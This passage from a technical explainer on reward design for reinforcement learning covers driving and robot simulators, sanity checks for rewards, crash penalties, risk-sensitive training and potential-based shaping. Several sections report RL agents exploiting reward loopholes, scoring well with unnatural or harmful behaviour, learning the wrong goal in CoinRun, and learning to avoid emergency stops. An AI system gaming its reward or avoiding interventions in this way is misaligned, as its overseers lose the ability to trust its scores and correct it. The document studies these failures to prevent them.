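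He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. Its reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, control effort and distance to other vehicles. They compared their information-seeking program with two simpler methods, one that picked test roads at random and one that picked the most crowded roads, using a difficulty score that rose as cars and cones got closer. With simulated designers, their program led to better rewards than either.

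One of the roads it proposed had only two other cars, and the car crashed there. A designer who looked for failures only in dense traffic would have missed this case. The crowded roads, which tended to resemble one another, caused fewer failures, probably because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with them.

In a second study, 14 robotics experts designed rewards over four rounds. On unseen roads, rewards designed with the program's help led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, leaving the track or stopping. The experts all came from the authors' institution, and four rounds is short compared with a real project. Some of the most useful roads triggered none of the violation tests. On several of them, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts disliked but a collision count would not include.

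Extending the idea to reinforcement learning would take a lot of computation. The program has to work out how the car would drive for every plausible reward on every candidate road. With 100 rewards and 100 roads, that means 10,000 planning problems per round, and with reinforcement learning each could become a training run. He and Dragan leave this problem open. Their program can also only propose roads the simulator can generate, so it could not have found the lava unless someone had put lava in the simulator.

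### Eight checks for a driving reward

Designers can find many mistakes in a reward with pencil and paper. Knox and colleagues offer eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can carry out before training. They treat failing any of five as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the other three as a warning.

| Stage | Check | What the designer does | Result of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Full description | Write down the reward, ending rule, discount factor and length of a time step | Warning |
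| Before training | Missing outcomes | List everything that matters about a journey and look for a term that measures it | Fault |
| Before training | Double counting | Look for two terms that measure the same outcome | Warning |
| Before training | Unsafe shaping | Separate outcomes from hints about how to drive, and keep hints only if a known method makes them safe | Fault |
| Before training | Order of preference | Score pairs of journeys that everyone would rank the same way | Fault |
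| Before training | Tolerance of risk | Find the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | Fault |
| After training | Loopholes | Score a journey with the odd behaviour and again without it | Fault |
| During revision | Trial and error | Change the task reward only to measure outcomes better | Warning |

A driving reward should account for many outcomes. Knox and colleagues name progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. They judged that each of the ten rewards they examined in detail left out at least one, though they admit this judgment is subjective. Leaving out an outcome may do no harm in the simulator if driving that scores well there happens to produce it anyway. If the environment then changes, such driving may no longer produce that outcome, and the reward won't penalize the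 loss.

Ranking outcomes by their total reward often exposes faults that look harmless in the formula. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and a small amount for gaining speed. It subtracts 2 points for being fully in the wrong lane and, if damage runs from 0 to 1, only 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate that arriving scores 1,003 points and staying parked scores 0. Driving halfway and then crashing scores 501 (500 for progress plus 3 for speed, minus 2 for being in the wrong lane), so crashing ranks far above staying parked.

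Even a simple reward for progress can fail this check. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route the car completes. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway. Another cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both earn an average reward of 0.5, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

A reward can rank these journeys correctly and still accept far too much risk. Isele and colleagues published a reward in 2018 for crossing an intersection where other vehicles may be hidden from view. It gives 1 point for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds, that a crash happens halfway, and that a car that never moves runs into the time limit of 20 seconds. The three outcomes then score:

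- success: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crash: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- staying put: −1

The reward ranks them in the right order. To find its tolerance of risk, let p be the share of crossings that succeed and set the average score of driving equal to the score of staying put:

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, so driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six. At that rate, it completes about 5.1 crossings for every crash. If each crossing is 20 metres long and the crash happens halfway through the next one, the car travels about 0.11 kilometres per collision.

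A designer might never notice this in a simulator where the car succeeds 99.9% of the time. But if fog limits even the best possible policy to 90%, driving scores 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 10.1 = −0.29 on average, which is still better than −1. A policy retrained in fog with this reward would keep driving and crash in one crossing out of ten, even though a sensible driver would wait.

None of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could test in this way required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimate such a driver does and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The figures also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but even large errors in those assumptions wouldn't close a gap of this size.

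The check for loopholes needs a trained policy. When a car does something odd, the designer estimates the journey's score, changes the journey just enough to remove the odd behaviour, and estimates the score again. If the first score is higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. A common loophole is driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. The check would also detect the loophole that let the self-play policy avoid the red-light penalty.

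Choosing the weights remains difficult because the designer has to compare minutes, litres of fuel and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. Governments already do this for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Because such a figure comes from outside the simulator, the designer doesn't have to tune it until one particular car drives well.

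### Tuning a reward until it works

Knox and colleagues found that trial and error was the usual way to design a reward in the projects they surveyed. They warn that it can overfit the reward to the exact conditions in which the designer tested it, including the environment, the learning algorithm and the length of training. Designers probably train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so even the final training run may differ from the ones they used for tuning. Overfitting also biases comparisons between algorithms, because the reward suits whichever algorithm the designer used to tune it.

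Tuning also hides loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in published driving research, and they suspect that designers had noticed them and patched the reward. Such patches would leave any loopholes that appear only on other roads or in other traffic.

They accept two uses of trial and error. Designers may tune shaping terms kept separate from the task reward, since those terms are part of the learning method. Designers may also change the task reward when they learn more about what they want by watching the car. For example, a designer who sees the car brake late and frighten its passengers has learned that comfort matters, and should add it to the task reward.

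When Knox and colleagues wrote this, they knew of no research on the consequences of trial-and-error tuning. Booth and colleagues later studied them in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), whose subtitle names two problems with such rewards, overfitting and invalid task specifications. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Booth and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to tune as few as four reward weights, even in tasks small enough to list every state in a table.

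Muslimani and colleagues tried to make tuning easier by turning the order of preference into a running score. An expert watches pairs of video clips and picks the better one in each pair. The score compares these choices with the ranking that the reward gives, and if there are no ties, it equals

(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

If a reward agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs and disagrees on the other 3, its score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

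The researchers asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad between two flags. All of them could see how many points their reward gave to each clip, but only six also saw the agreement score. The researchers then trained new policies with each person's final reward. These policies landed on the pad in an average of 63% of attempts for the group that saw the score and 20% for the other group. The size of this difference is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people and the standard errors were about 20 percentage points.

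The approach is promising because participants tuned their rewards without training any policies, so they couldn't overfit to a learning algorithm. They could still overfit to the clips, which all came from one environment. A designer who worries about icy roads would need to include clips of driving on ice. Tuning was also still laborious, as people with the score changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

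Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models directly on the expert's choices, using a smooth version of the score. In Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator, these rewards produced driving styles that each matched a different set of preferences. The styles were more distinct than those produced by rewards trained with the usual loss function.

Language models can now do the tuning as well. The model writes a reward as code, a program trains a policy with it, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared such systems on four groups of simulated robot tasks and tested 30 choices in how to run the search for a reward. Only four clearly helped. Many of the others came from earlier systems but had small or inconclusive effects on new tasks and in new combinations. This evidence concerns search methods rather than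 individual rewards, but it suggests that success in one setting is a poor guide to success in the next.

Robots with high scores didn't always do what people wanted. Two of the researchers watched humanoid robots that had learned to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Two simple scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In a care task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A faster search finds rewards like these sooner, but it doesn't account for outcomes that the score leaves out.

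### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a perfect task reward doesn't guarantee that the policy learns to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic demonstration, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the policy learned to reach it reliably.

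The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

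The lava problem looks similar but has a different cause. The robot in the yard scored highly under a faulty reward, whereas the CoinRun character scored poorly under a correct one, since a missed coin earns nothing. Further training on the same reward with the coins moved would have corrected the policy.

In another test, the policy and the critic had learned different goals, and neither goal was reaching the coin that earned the reward. The critic, which PPO trains alongside the policy, estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, its estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. The policy had instead learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the character ran straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic's estimate fell once the character had passed the wall.

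Variety in training helps if it separates the intended goal from the one the policy might learn instead. CoinRun's levels already varied greatly in their obstacles, but that variety did not separate reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the policy went for the coin far more often in the test.

A designer who doesn't know which false goal the policy might learn can't choose that 2% by hand. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose letting an adversary choose the levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which they define as

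regret = best possible expected return in the level − the policy's expected return there

A policy that always runs to the right has no regret when the coin is at the right-hand end, but high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore selects levels with displaced coins until the policy learns to pursue them. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores wouldn't work as well, because the adversary could pick unsolvable levels. Regret on those levels is zero, since even the best policy scores nothing.

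They prove two results about this approach. A level is distinguishing if a policy can pursue the false goal perfectly there and still fall more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in use, with all returns between 0 and 1. Suppose training finds a policy within ε of the best average return. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the false goal everywhere and, in use, fall more than βC short of the best possible return.

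Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. A policy that always pursues the false goal loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within that margin. If every level in use is distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same policy loses more than 0.8 out of a possible 1. This could happen under ordinary domain randomisation, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

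The other result applies when the policy can see which level it is in. If the policy's largest regret over all possible levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return on any mixture of those levels is within ε of the best possible. This holds because some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture. A weaker version of the guarantee holds when the policy can't observe everything about the level.

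Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In the simplest, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Domain randomisation taught the right goal only when at least about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced of these methods also creates new levels by editing existing ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it was very robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

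In practice, developers rarely know the best possible return, so the adversary has to estimate it, for instance from the best result so far. This failed in a maze where the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels usually had many chests and few keys, while the distinguishing levels had few chests and many keys. With few chests, the mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated the best possible return and missed the distinguishing levels. The advanced method then did worse than plain domain randomisation. A method that can only replay levels it has already seen also fails if none of them is a distinguishing level.

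The guarantee covers only levels the simulator can produce, and it assumes that the written reward is correct in all of them, including the rare ones the adversary selects. In the yard with lava, the written reward gives 16 points to the direct route and 10 to the detour. A robot that takes the detour has a regret of 6 by that measure, so the adversary would keep presenting the yard until the robot learned to cross the lava.

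## Setting penalties for crashes and rule violations

After setting the task reward, the designer decides how large the penalty should be for a crash or a broken traffic rule. A penalty can affect a policy only if the penalized event happens during training. If the car never crashes in the simulator, a crash penalty of 1,000 points produces the same rewards as no penalty.

### How large the penalty has to be

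The robot on the platform can take a short route with 8 steps along an edge or a safe route with four more steps. With a fall penalty of 100 points and a slip chance of 0.001, the short route scores higher. Suppose the designer tries to fix this by raising the penalty, F. The safe route scores higher on average if

F × [1 − (1 − p)⁸] > 4

where p is the slip chance per edge step, so the part in square brackets is the chance of a fall.

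| Slip chance in training | Penalty above which the safe route wins |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 12 |
| 0.01 | about 52 |
| 0.001 | about 502 |
| 0.0001 | about 5,002 |
| 0 | no penalty is enough |

For small slip chances, the condition is roughly F × p > 0.5, where F is the penalty and p is the slip chance, so halving the slip chance doubles the penalty the designer needs. On a floor without slips, the best policy takes the short route whatever the penalty. While the robot is learning, its own random actions can still make it fall, which can make it cautious, but this effect fades as its actions become less random.

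A huge penalty for a very rare event also makes learning depend on luck. At a slip chance of 0.0001, 1,000 training trips along the edge have a 45% chance of including no fall, which would make the short route look safe. With a penalty of 5,002, a single fall in those trips lowers the average return by about 5 points, and two falls lower it by about 10.

The designer therefore has to set the penalty and the training disturbances together. Raising the slip chance in training to 0.01 would make the robot take the safe route with the original penalty of 100. Keeping the slip chance at 0.001 and raising the penalty above 502 would have the same effect on this platform, but could make the robot too cautious elsewhere. Suppose charging is worth 100 points, and the only route in another building runs along an edge with a slip chance of 0.05. With a fall penalty of 100, the trip scores about 56 points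 on average, so it is worth making. With a penalty of 502, it scores about −79, and a robot retrained there would never charge, which is the wrong decision if a fall is only as bad as 100 extra steps.

Most rewards in the driving simulator highway-env have only a speed term and a collision term. According to *Rewards*, a page of the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulator, they include nothing for keeping a safe distance because a car should learn to do so if the vehicle in front could brake at any time. The car can learn this only if vehicles brake suddenly in training, and it has no reason to prepare for harder braking than it meets there.

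Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, raised the penalty for risky driving near the edge of a simulated race track from 1 point to 200. Over 1,000 test episodes, they counted 721 moments off the track for a PPO policy trained with the old reward and 5 with the new one. With DDPG, another learning algorithm, the count hardly changed, from 771 to 769. They also raised the reward for exploring new parts of the track and lengthened the training episodes from 700 steps to 1,200, so the higher penalty may not explain all of PPO's improvement. They didn't change the environment during testing, so the improvement isn't evidence of robustness to environmental changes.

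### When the policy stops trying

A penalty can also be so large that the policy learns to avoid the task, like the beginner driver who may learn never to move when a collision subtracts 200 points. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) observed this in *Trajectory First* with a simulated robot arm that had to press a button in a box. Their usual reward gave points for pressing the button down and subtracted up to 0.2 points per step for hitting the box. When they greatly increased the collision penalty, a standard method for training several different policies at once produced policies that avoided both the box and the button and earned returns close to zero.

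The researchers then kept the same reward but changed the training procedure. The new procedure first searched for complete arm movements that pressed the button, then gave the best ones to the learning algorithm as examples. Returns were lower than with the normal penalty, but all the policies pressed the button. Pressing it was therefore still worthwhile under the larger penalty, and the standard method had failed to learn to do so. Training and testing used the same task, so the experiment concerns learning rather than environment shift.

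### Subtracting points or scaling down progress

Most designers subtract a fixed amount for each collision. The reward is the same whether the car passes one centimetre or one metre from a wall, so the policy learns to drive as close to the wall as the disturbances in training allow. If the penalty is too small, the policy earns more reward by making faster progress, even if it sometimes crashes.

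Some rewards penalize faster collisions more heavily. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the penalty is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a weight, so the penalty at 10 m/s is twice the penalty at a standstill. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) subtract 25 points for a collision at a standstill and 50 for one at top speed. Unlike a fixed penalty, both rewards give the car an incentive to brake even when it can no longer avoid the collision.

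A reward can also multiply progress by factors that fall when the car drives badly. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) does this for a driving policy, using separate factors such as speed, lane position and time to collision. Most factors range from 0.1 to 1. If a car makes one unit of progress while its time-to-collision factor is 0.2 and the others are 1, its reward is 0.2 instead of 1. The policy therefore gains little by rushing towards another vehicle, but moving forward still earns more than standing still.

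Multiplying the progress reward by penalty factors has drawbacks near a hazard. When progress is zero, the factors have no effect, so they don't penalize a car that stops in a dangerous place. Having several faults at once can also reduce the benefit of correcting any one of them. With two factors at 0.1, the car keeps 1% of its progress reward. Correcting one fault raises this to 10%, a gain of 0.09 points per unit of progress. If that fault were the only one, correcting it would gain 0.9 points.

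Multiplication alone also never brings the reward for a crash below zero. *Beyond Policy Support* therefore subtracts further penalties when the car is about to collide or leave the road. It also replaces the entire reward for a 3.2-second stretch with −5 if the car collides or goes more than half a metre off the road, so a scrape and a high-speed crash receive the same reward for that stretch.

### Ending the episode

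Ending the episode after a crash acts as a penalty even if the designer sets none, because the policy loses all later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 point per step has an expected future return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and it loses all of that return if it falls.

*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy human movements, discouraged falling by ending the episode when a character fell. This also improved the training data, which would otherwise have consisted largely of characters struggling on the ground. However, the policy gets no practice beyond the point where the episode ends, so it has not learned what to do if a harder push in a new environment takes it past that point.

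Ending an episode cuts off future reward, and that loss can outweigh everything else in the reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert supervises a policy and triggers an emergency stop when necessary. In one experiment, the researchers ended the episode at each stop but attached no penalty to it. The policy still learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate at the task collapsed. The researchers recommend truncation instead, in which the episode ends but the learning algorithm still counts the estimated value of the next state, so the stop carries no hidden penalty.

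If rewards are mostly negative, the agent benefits from ending the episode early. Suppose the robot on the platform still loses 1 point per step, but a fall now ends the episode and subtracts 5 points. The robot loses 7 points in total if it walks two steps and jumps off the edge, but 10 if it walks to the charging station.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) used a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep upright to show how ending episodes early can encourage failure. The controller received a penalty at each step that depended on how far the pendulum was from upright. Ending the episode when the pendulum tilted too far prevented the controller from letting it hang down, but the controller could then avoid further penalties by pushing it past the limit. The paper suggests an extra penalty for ending early, a bonus for every step survived, or rewards that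 are never negative. Farama Foundation forbids negative rewards in highway-env for the same reason, since a car might otherwise learn to crash early.

A survival bonus can cause the opposite problem. If the robot on the platform receives 2 points for each step it survives and loses 1 point per step taken, it gains 1 point for every extra step it spends wandering. Unless reaching the charging station earns more than wandering does, the robot will never go there.

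A penalty for waiting can also make crashing the higher-scoring choice. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but if the car loses half a point for each second it waits and 20 points for a collision, crashing loses fewer points once the wait exceeds 40 seconds. A designer could easily miss this if every obstacle in training clears within ten seconds. In their own reward, Abouelazm and colleagues end the episode without a penalty when time runs out.

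A rule for ending episodes can also make behaviour very sensitive to a reward weight. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a collision with another vehicle ends a car's trip only if the weight C is at least 0.5. At 10 m/s, a car with a weight of 0.49 loses 0.98 points and drives on, while a car with a weight of 0.5 loses 1 point and any reward it could have earned later.

### Penalising risk before contact

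A graded penalty starts before an accident and grows as the policy gets closer to one, so it can create a safety margin even if training contains no accidents.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) compared this approach with a larger collision penalty. A simulated robot arm had to reach past two upright pillars that its policy couldn't observe. The pillars drifted by up to 15 millimetres around fixed positions. Hao trained the policies on pillars with a radius of 30 millimetres, then tested them on pillars with radii of up to 55 millimetres.

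The basic reward subtracted 0.2 points for each step inside a pillar. The arm could pass through the pillars, so a collision didn't end the episode. The graded version added a penalty within 80 millimetres of a pillar's surface:

penalty per step = 1.5 × [(80 − clearance in mm) / 80]²

This subtracts 1.5 points at the surface, 0.24 points at 48 millimetres and nothing at 80. In the results below, safe success means the arm reached its goal without touching a pillar.

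| Reward | Training runs | Average smallest clearance | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty of 0.2 plus graded penalty | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

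All four rewards gave similar results on the training pillars. On the largest pillars, every run with the graded penalty kept a safe success rate of at least 50%, while only 2 of the 10 runs with a collision penalty of 10 did. The full reward also penalized passing over the pillars, but that doesn't explain the result, because safe success on the largest pillars dropped to 7.5% when Hao removed only the graded penalty.

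The total penalty for touching a pillar doesn't explain it either. With the graded penalty, the arm lost at least 1.7 points per step of contact, less than in the runs with a penalty of 5 or 10. The more likely reason is the distance from the pillars at which the penalty applies. An arm that stays more than 15 millimetres from the pillars' usual surfaces can't touch them in training, except through its own random movements, so a collision penalty gives it almost no reason to move further away. Hao didn't test penalties above 10. A larger one might have helped, though it might also have outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

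The margin made paths about 19% longer. At the end of training, the arm reached 93.5% of its goals with the graded penalty and 99.0% without it. Because the policy couldn't observe the pillars, it followed the same path whatever their size, so increasing their radius by 25 millimetres reduced the margin from 48 to 23 millimetres. The experiment covers one simulated task, but the advantage also appeared with two other learning algorithms and when the policy could observe the pillars.

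Hao let the arm pass through the pillars because, in preliminary runs where collisions ended the episode, the policy without the graded penalty ended up colliding every time. The negative rewards may have caused this. An arm 30 centimetres from its goal loses 0.35 points per step under this reward, so a collision that deducts 0.2 points and ends the episode loses it less than one more step would.

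Abouelazm and colleagues used a graded penalty within a risk zone around other vehicles and obstacles. The size of the zone is based on the car's stopping distance, assuming that the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds before its driver reacts, then brakes gently at 4 m/s². With their settings, the zone in front of a stationary obstacle is about 5.7 metres long at 4 m/s and 9.7 metres long at 6 m/s, which encourages the car to slow down as it approaches. If ice halved the braking rate, the car would need about 9.9 metres to stop from 4 m/s, and a fixed policy that had learned the shorter distance could brake too late.

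They trained three policies to cross intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. All three rewards included the collision penalty. The first added only progress and traffic rules, the second also covered driving style and comfort, and the complete reward also included the risk penalty. They measured how often each policy crashed at three intersections that weren't used in training. A traffic density of 1.0 means the scene contains the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

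| Traffic density | Progress and rules | With style and comfort | With risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| 1.0 | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |

The risk penalty clearly reduced collisions without slowing the car much. At density 1.0, the average speed was 2.8 m/s, compared with 2.9 m/s for the reward with style and comfort. However, road departures replaced some of the collisions. At the same density, the car left the road in 12.8% of episodes with the risk penalty and in none without it. The combined rate of collisions and road departures still fell, from 62.7% to 51.6%.

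It's harder to tell whether the risk penalty made the car more robust to heavier traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues report placing vehicles at random during training but don't state the density, so the densest test traffic may not have been new to the car, even though the intersections were. With the risk penalty, the car was safer at every density, but its collisions still roughly doubled between densities 0.5 and 1.0, so it remained very sensitive to traffic.

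An earlier study of racing drones found a similar benefit with little loss of speed. Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty for approaching a gate away from its centre. They moved and turned the gates at random in training and tested each policy on 1,000 new arrangements. Without the penalty, the drone crashed on 2.5% of the tracks and passed the gates with an average safety margin of 0.67 metres. With a penalty that began 2.5 metres from the gate, it crashed on 0.8% and its average margin was 0.95 metres. Its lap time on the original track rose by about 1%, from 8.32 to 8.42 seconds. Starting the penalty at 5 metres gave almost the same margin and slightly slower laps.

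In another test, Song and colleagues trained and tested the drone on completely random tracks. The safety penalty reduced crashes from 47 to 26 in 1,000. They generated the test tracks the same way as the training tracks, so both experiments show that the penalty helps on unseen layouts from a familiar range. Neither experiment tested a change outside that range, such as a heavier drone or more widely displaced gates.

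### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

A designer can keep the penalty fixed and change how the policy weighs possible returns. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at a level of 5% is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes and at 100% is the average over all episodes.

In the platform example with a slip chance of 0.001 and a penalty of 100, the robot falls on about 0.8% of trips along the short route. These trips are all in the worst 5%, so about 16% of the trips in that group include a fall. Trips in the group lose an average of 10 + 16 = 26 points, compared with 14 for the safe route. A robot that maximises CVaR at the 5% level therefore takes the safe route, and would do so with any penalty above about 25. A robot that maximises the ordinary average would take the safe route only with a penalty above 502.

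But if the training floor has no slips, even the worst 5% of runs along the short route lose only 10 points. Neither caution about bad outcomes nor a higher penalty can teach the robot to avoid falls that never happen in training.

CVaR gives more weight to anything that makes an episode bad, including long delays, whereas a fall penalty affects only falls. CVaR can also hide progress early in training. If a controller reduces its falls from 30% of episodes to 10%, the worst 5% still all involve falls, so its CVaR score may not improve.

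In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) reduced this problem by maximising the ordinary average while requiring CVaR to stay above a threshold. They trained walking policies for a four-legged robot on flat ground, with varied joint settings and sensor noise, then tested them in eight changed simulations. All the policies had the same reward, so differences between them came from how they treated risk.

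When commands were delayed or speed measurements drifted, the most cautious policy, which used the worst 5% of outcomes, achieved nearly twice the average return of ordinary PPO. A moderately cautious policy, which used the worst 25%, did best when friction changed or sensor readings were outdated. PPO did best on a slope and with changed joint settings, the two conditions that Zeng and Dixit consider closest to training.

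They also tested each policy on a real robot, with 15 trials on each of three surfaces. All the policies succeeded every time on flat ground.

| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on artificial grass | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious (5%) | 55% | 85% | 1.01 |
| Moderate (25%) | 70% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Ordinary PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.09 |

With so few trials, the smaller differences could be due to chance. On the ramp, the most cautious policy took short steps and sometimes failed to climb, while PPO tended to lose its balance. These results suggest that more caution helps only up to a point.

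Zeng and Dixit also built a program that tries the policies on a new surface and selects the one that earns the most reward. On grass, it ruled out the most cautious policy, even though that policy succeeded most often. The training reward gave too little weight to staying upright, and the program had the same flaw because it used that reward to compare policies.

In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, Toadere (2025) trained two versions of a driving algorithm that learns a range of possible returns for each action. The standard version picks the action with the best average, while the cautious version considers only the lowest 10% of the estimates. Both versions trained with the same reward on a three-lane highway, with five runs each.

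The cautious version of the algorithm reduced the collision rate from 15.4% to 5.7% in the training environment, and from 25.0% to 13.0% among more aggressive drivers. But when traffic was 50% denser than in training, it crashed in 84.6% of episodes, compared with 86.8% for the standard version. A likely reason is that the algorithm had learned its estimates in lighter traffic, so even the most pessimistic ones may have been too optimistic.

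*DiffCVaR* (2026) used CVaR in a safety constraint that limits how the robot may move near obstacles. In tests with more obstacles than in training, it collided in 7.8% of runs, compared with 57.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With larger obstacles, the rates were 3.2% and 50.4%. The robot took more than twice as long to finish in both tests, and on average it came slightly closer to obstacles than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Moving slowly therefore seems to have helped more than keeping a wider gap.

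A single level of caution may not suit the environment where the policy is deployed. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, criticise methods that vary only the CVaR level for covering a narrow range of attitudes to risk. They instead train a navigation policy with many different weightings of good and bad outcomes, and optimise it for deployment against the worst of these weightings.

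A designer can also plan for disturbances that the simulator doesn't produce. The method in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) starts from an estimate of the transition rule and maximises the return under the worst rule within a fixed distance of it. If those rules allowed the robot on the platform a slip chance of up to 0.01, the short route would lose 17.7 points in the worst case, and the robot would take the safe route even if it never slipped in the simulator. The designer still has to decide which events are possible, because the method considers only outcomes that have some probability under a chosen prior distribution. Lu and colleagues tested it on a toy problem and on investment portfolios, so its value for robots has yet to be shown.

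## Guiding learning with shaping terms

Penalties discourage mistakes, but they don't help a policy find the task reward. If a robot earns points only for reaching a charging station, it may wander for thousands of episodes before it gets there by chance. Designers therefore add shaping terms, such as a point for every metre the robot moves towards the station. But if a term is carelessly written, the policy may learn to maximise it instead of doing the task. For example, if the robot loses nothing for moving away from the station, it can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving.

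### A bonus that the robot pays back

The obvious repair is to subtract a point for every metre in the wrong direction, so that a round trip earns nothing. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a general version of this repair leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential. Whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′, the shaping adds

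F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. The potentials can be any numbers, sensible or not. The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal with the original one.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to room A, where it collects 10 points, and the right corridor leads to room B, where it collects 8. The episode then ends. B has a potential of 5, every other state has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). With shaping, a robot that goes right gains 5 points when it enters B and loses them when it leaves. Its total is 5 + 8 − 5 = 8, the same as without shaping, so going left is still better.

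The proof works the same way for any episode. If the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the shaping adds this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel, as does every later pair, in what mathematicians call a telescoping sum. Only the two ends remain:

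γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of 0, the shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so a policy that was 2 points better than another is still 2 points better. This holds even when outcomes are random, because the intermediate potentials cancel in every episode. If episodes never end, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the result is the same, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

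The theorem's converse, which Fu and colleagues restate, is that no other kind of added reward is certain to preserve the best policy if the designer doesn't know the transition rule.

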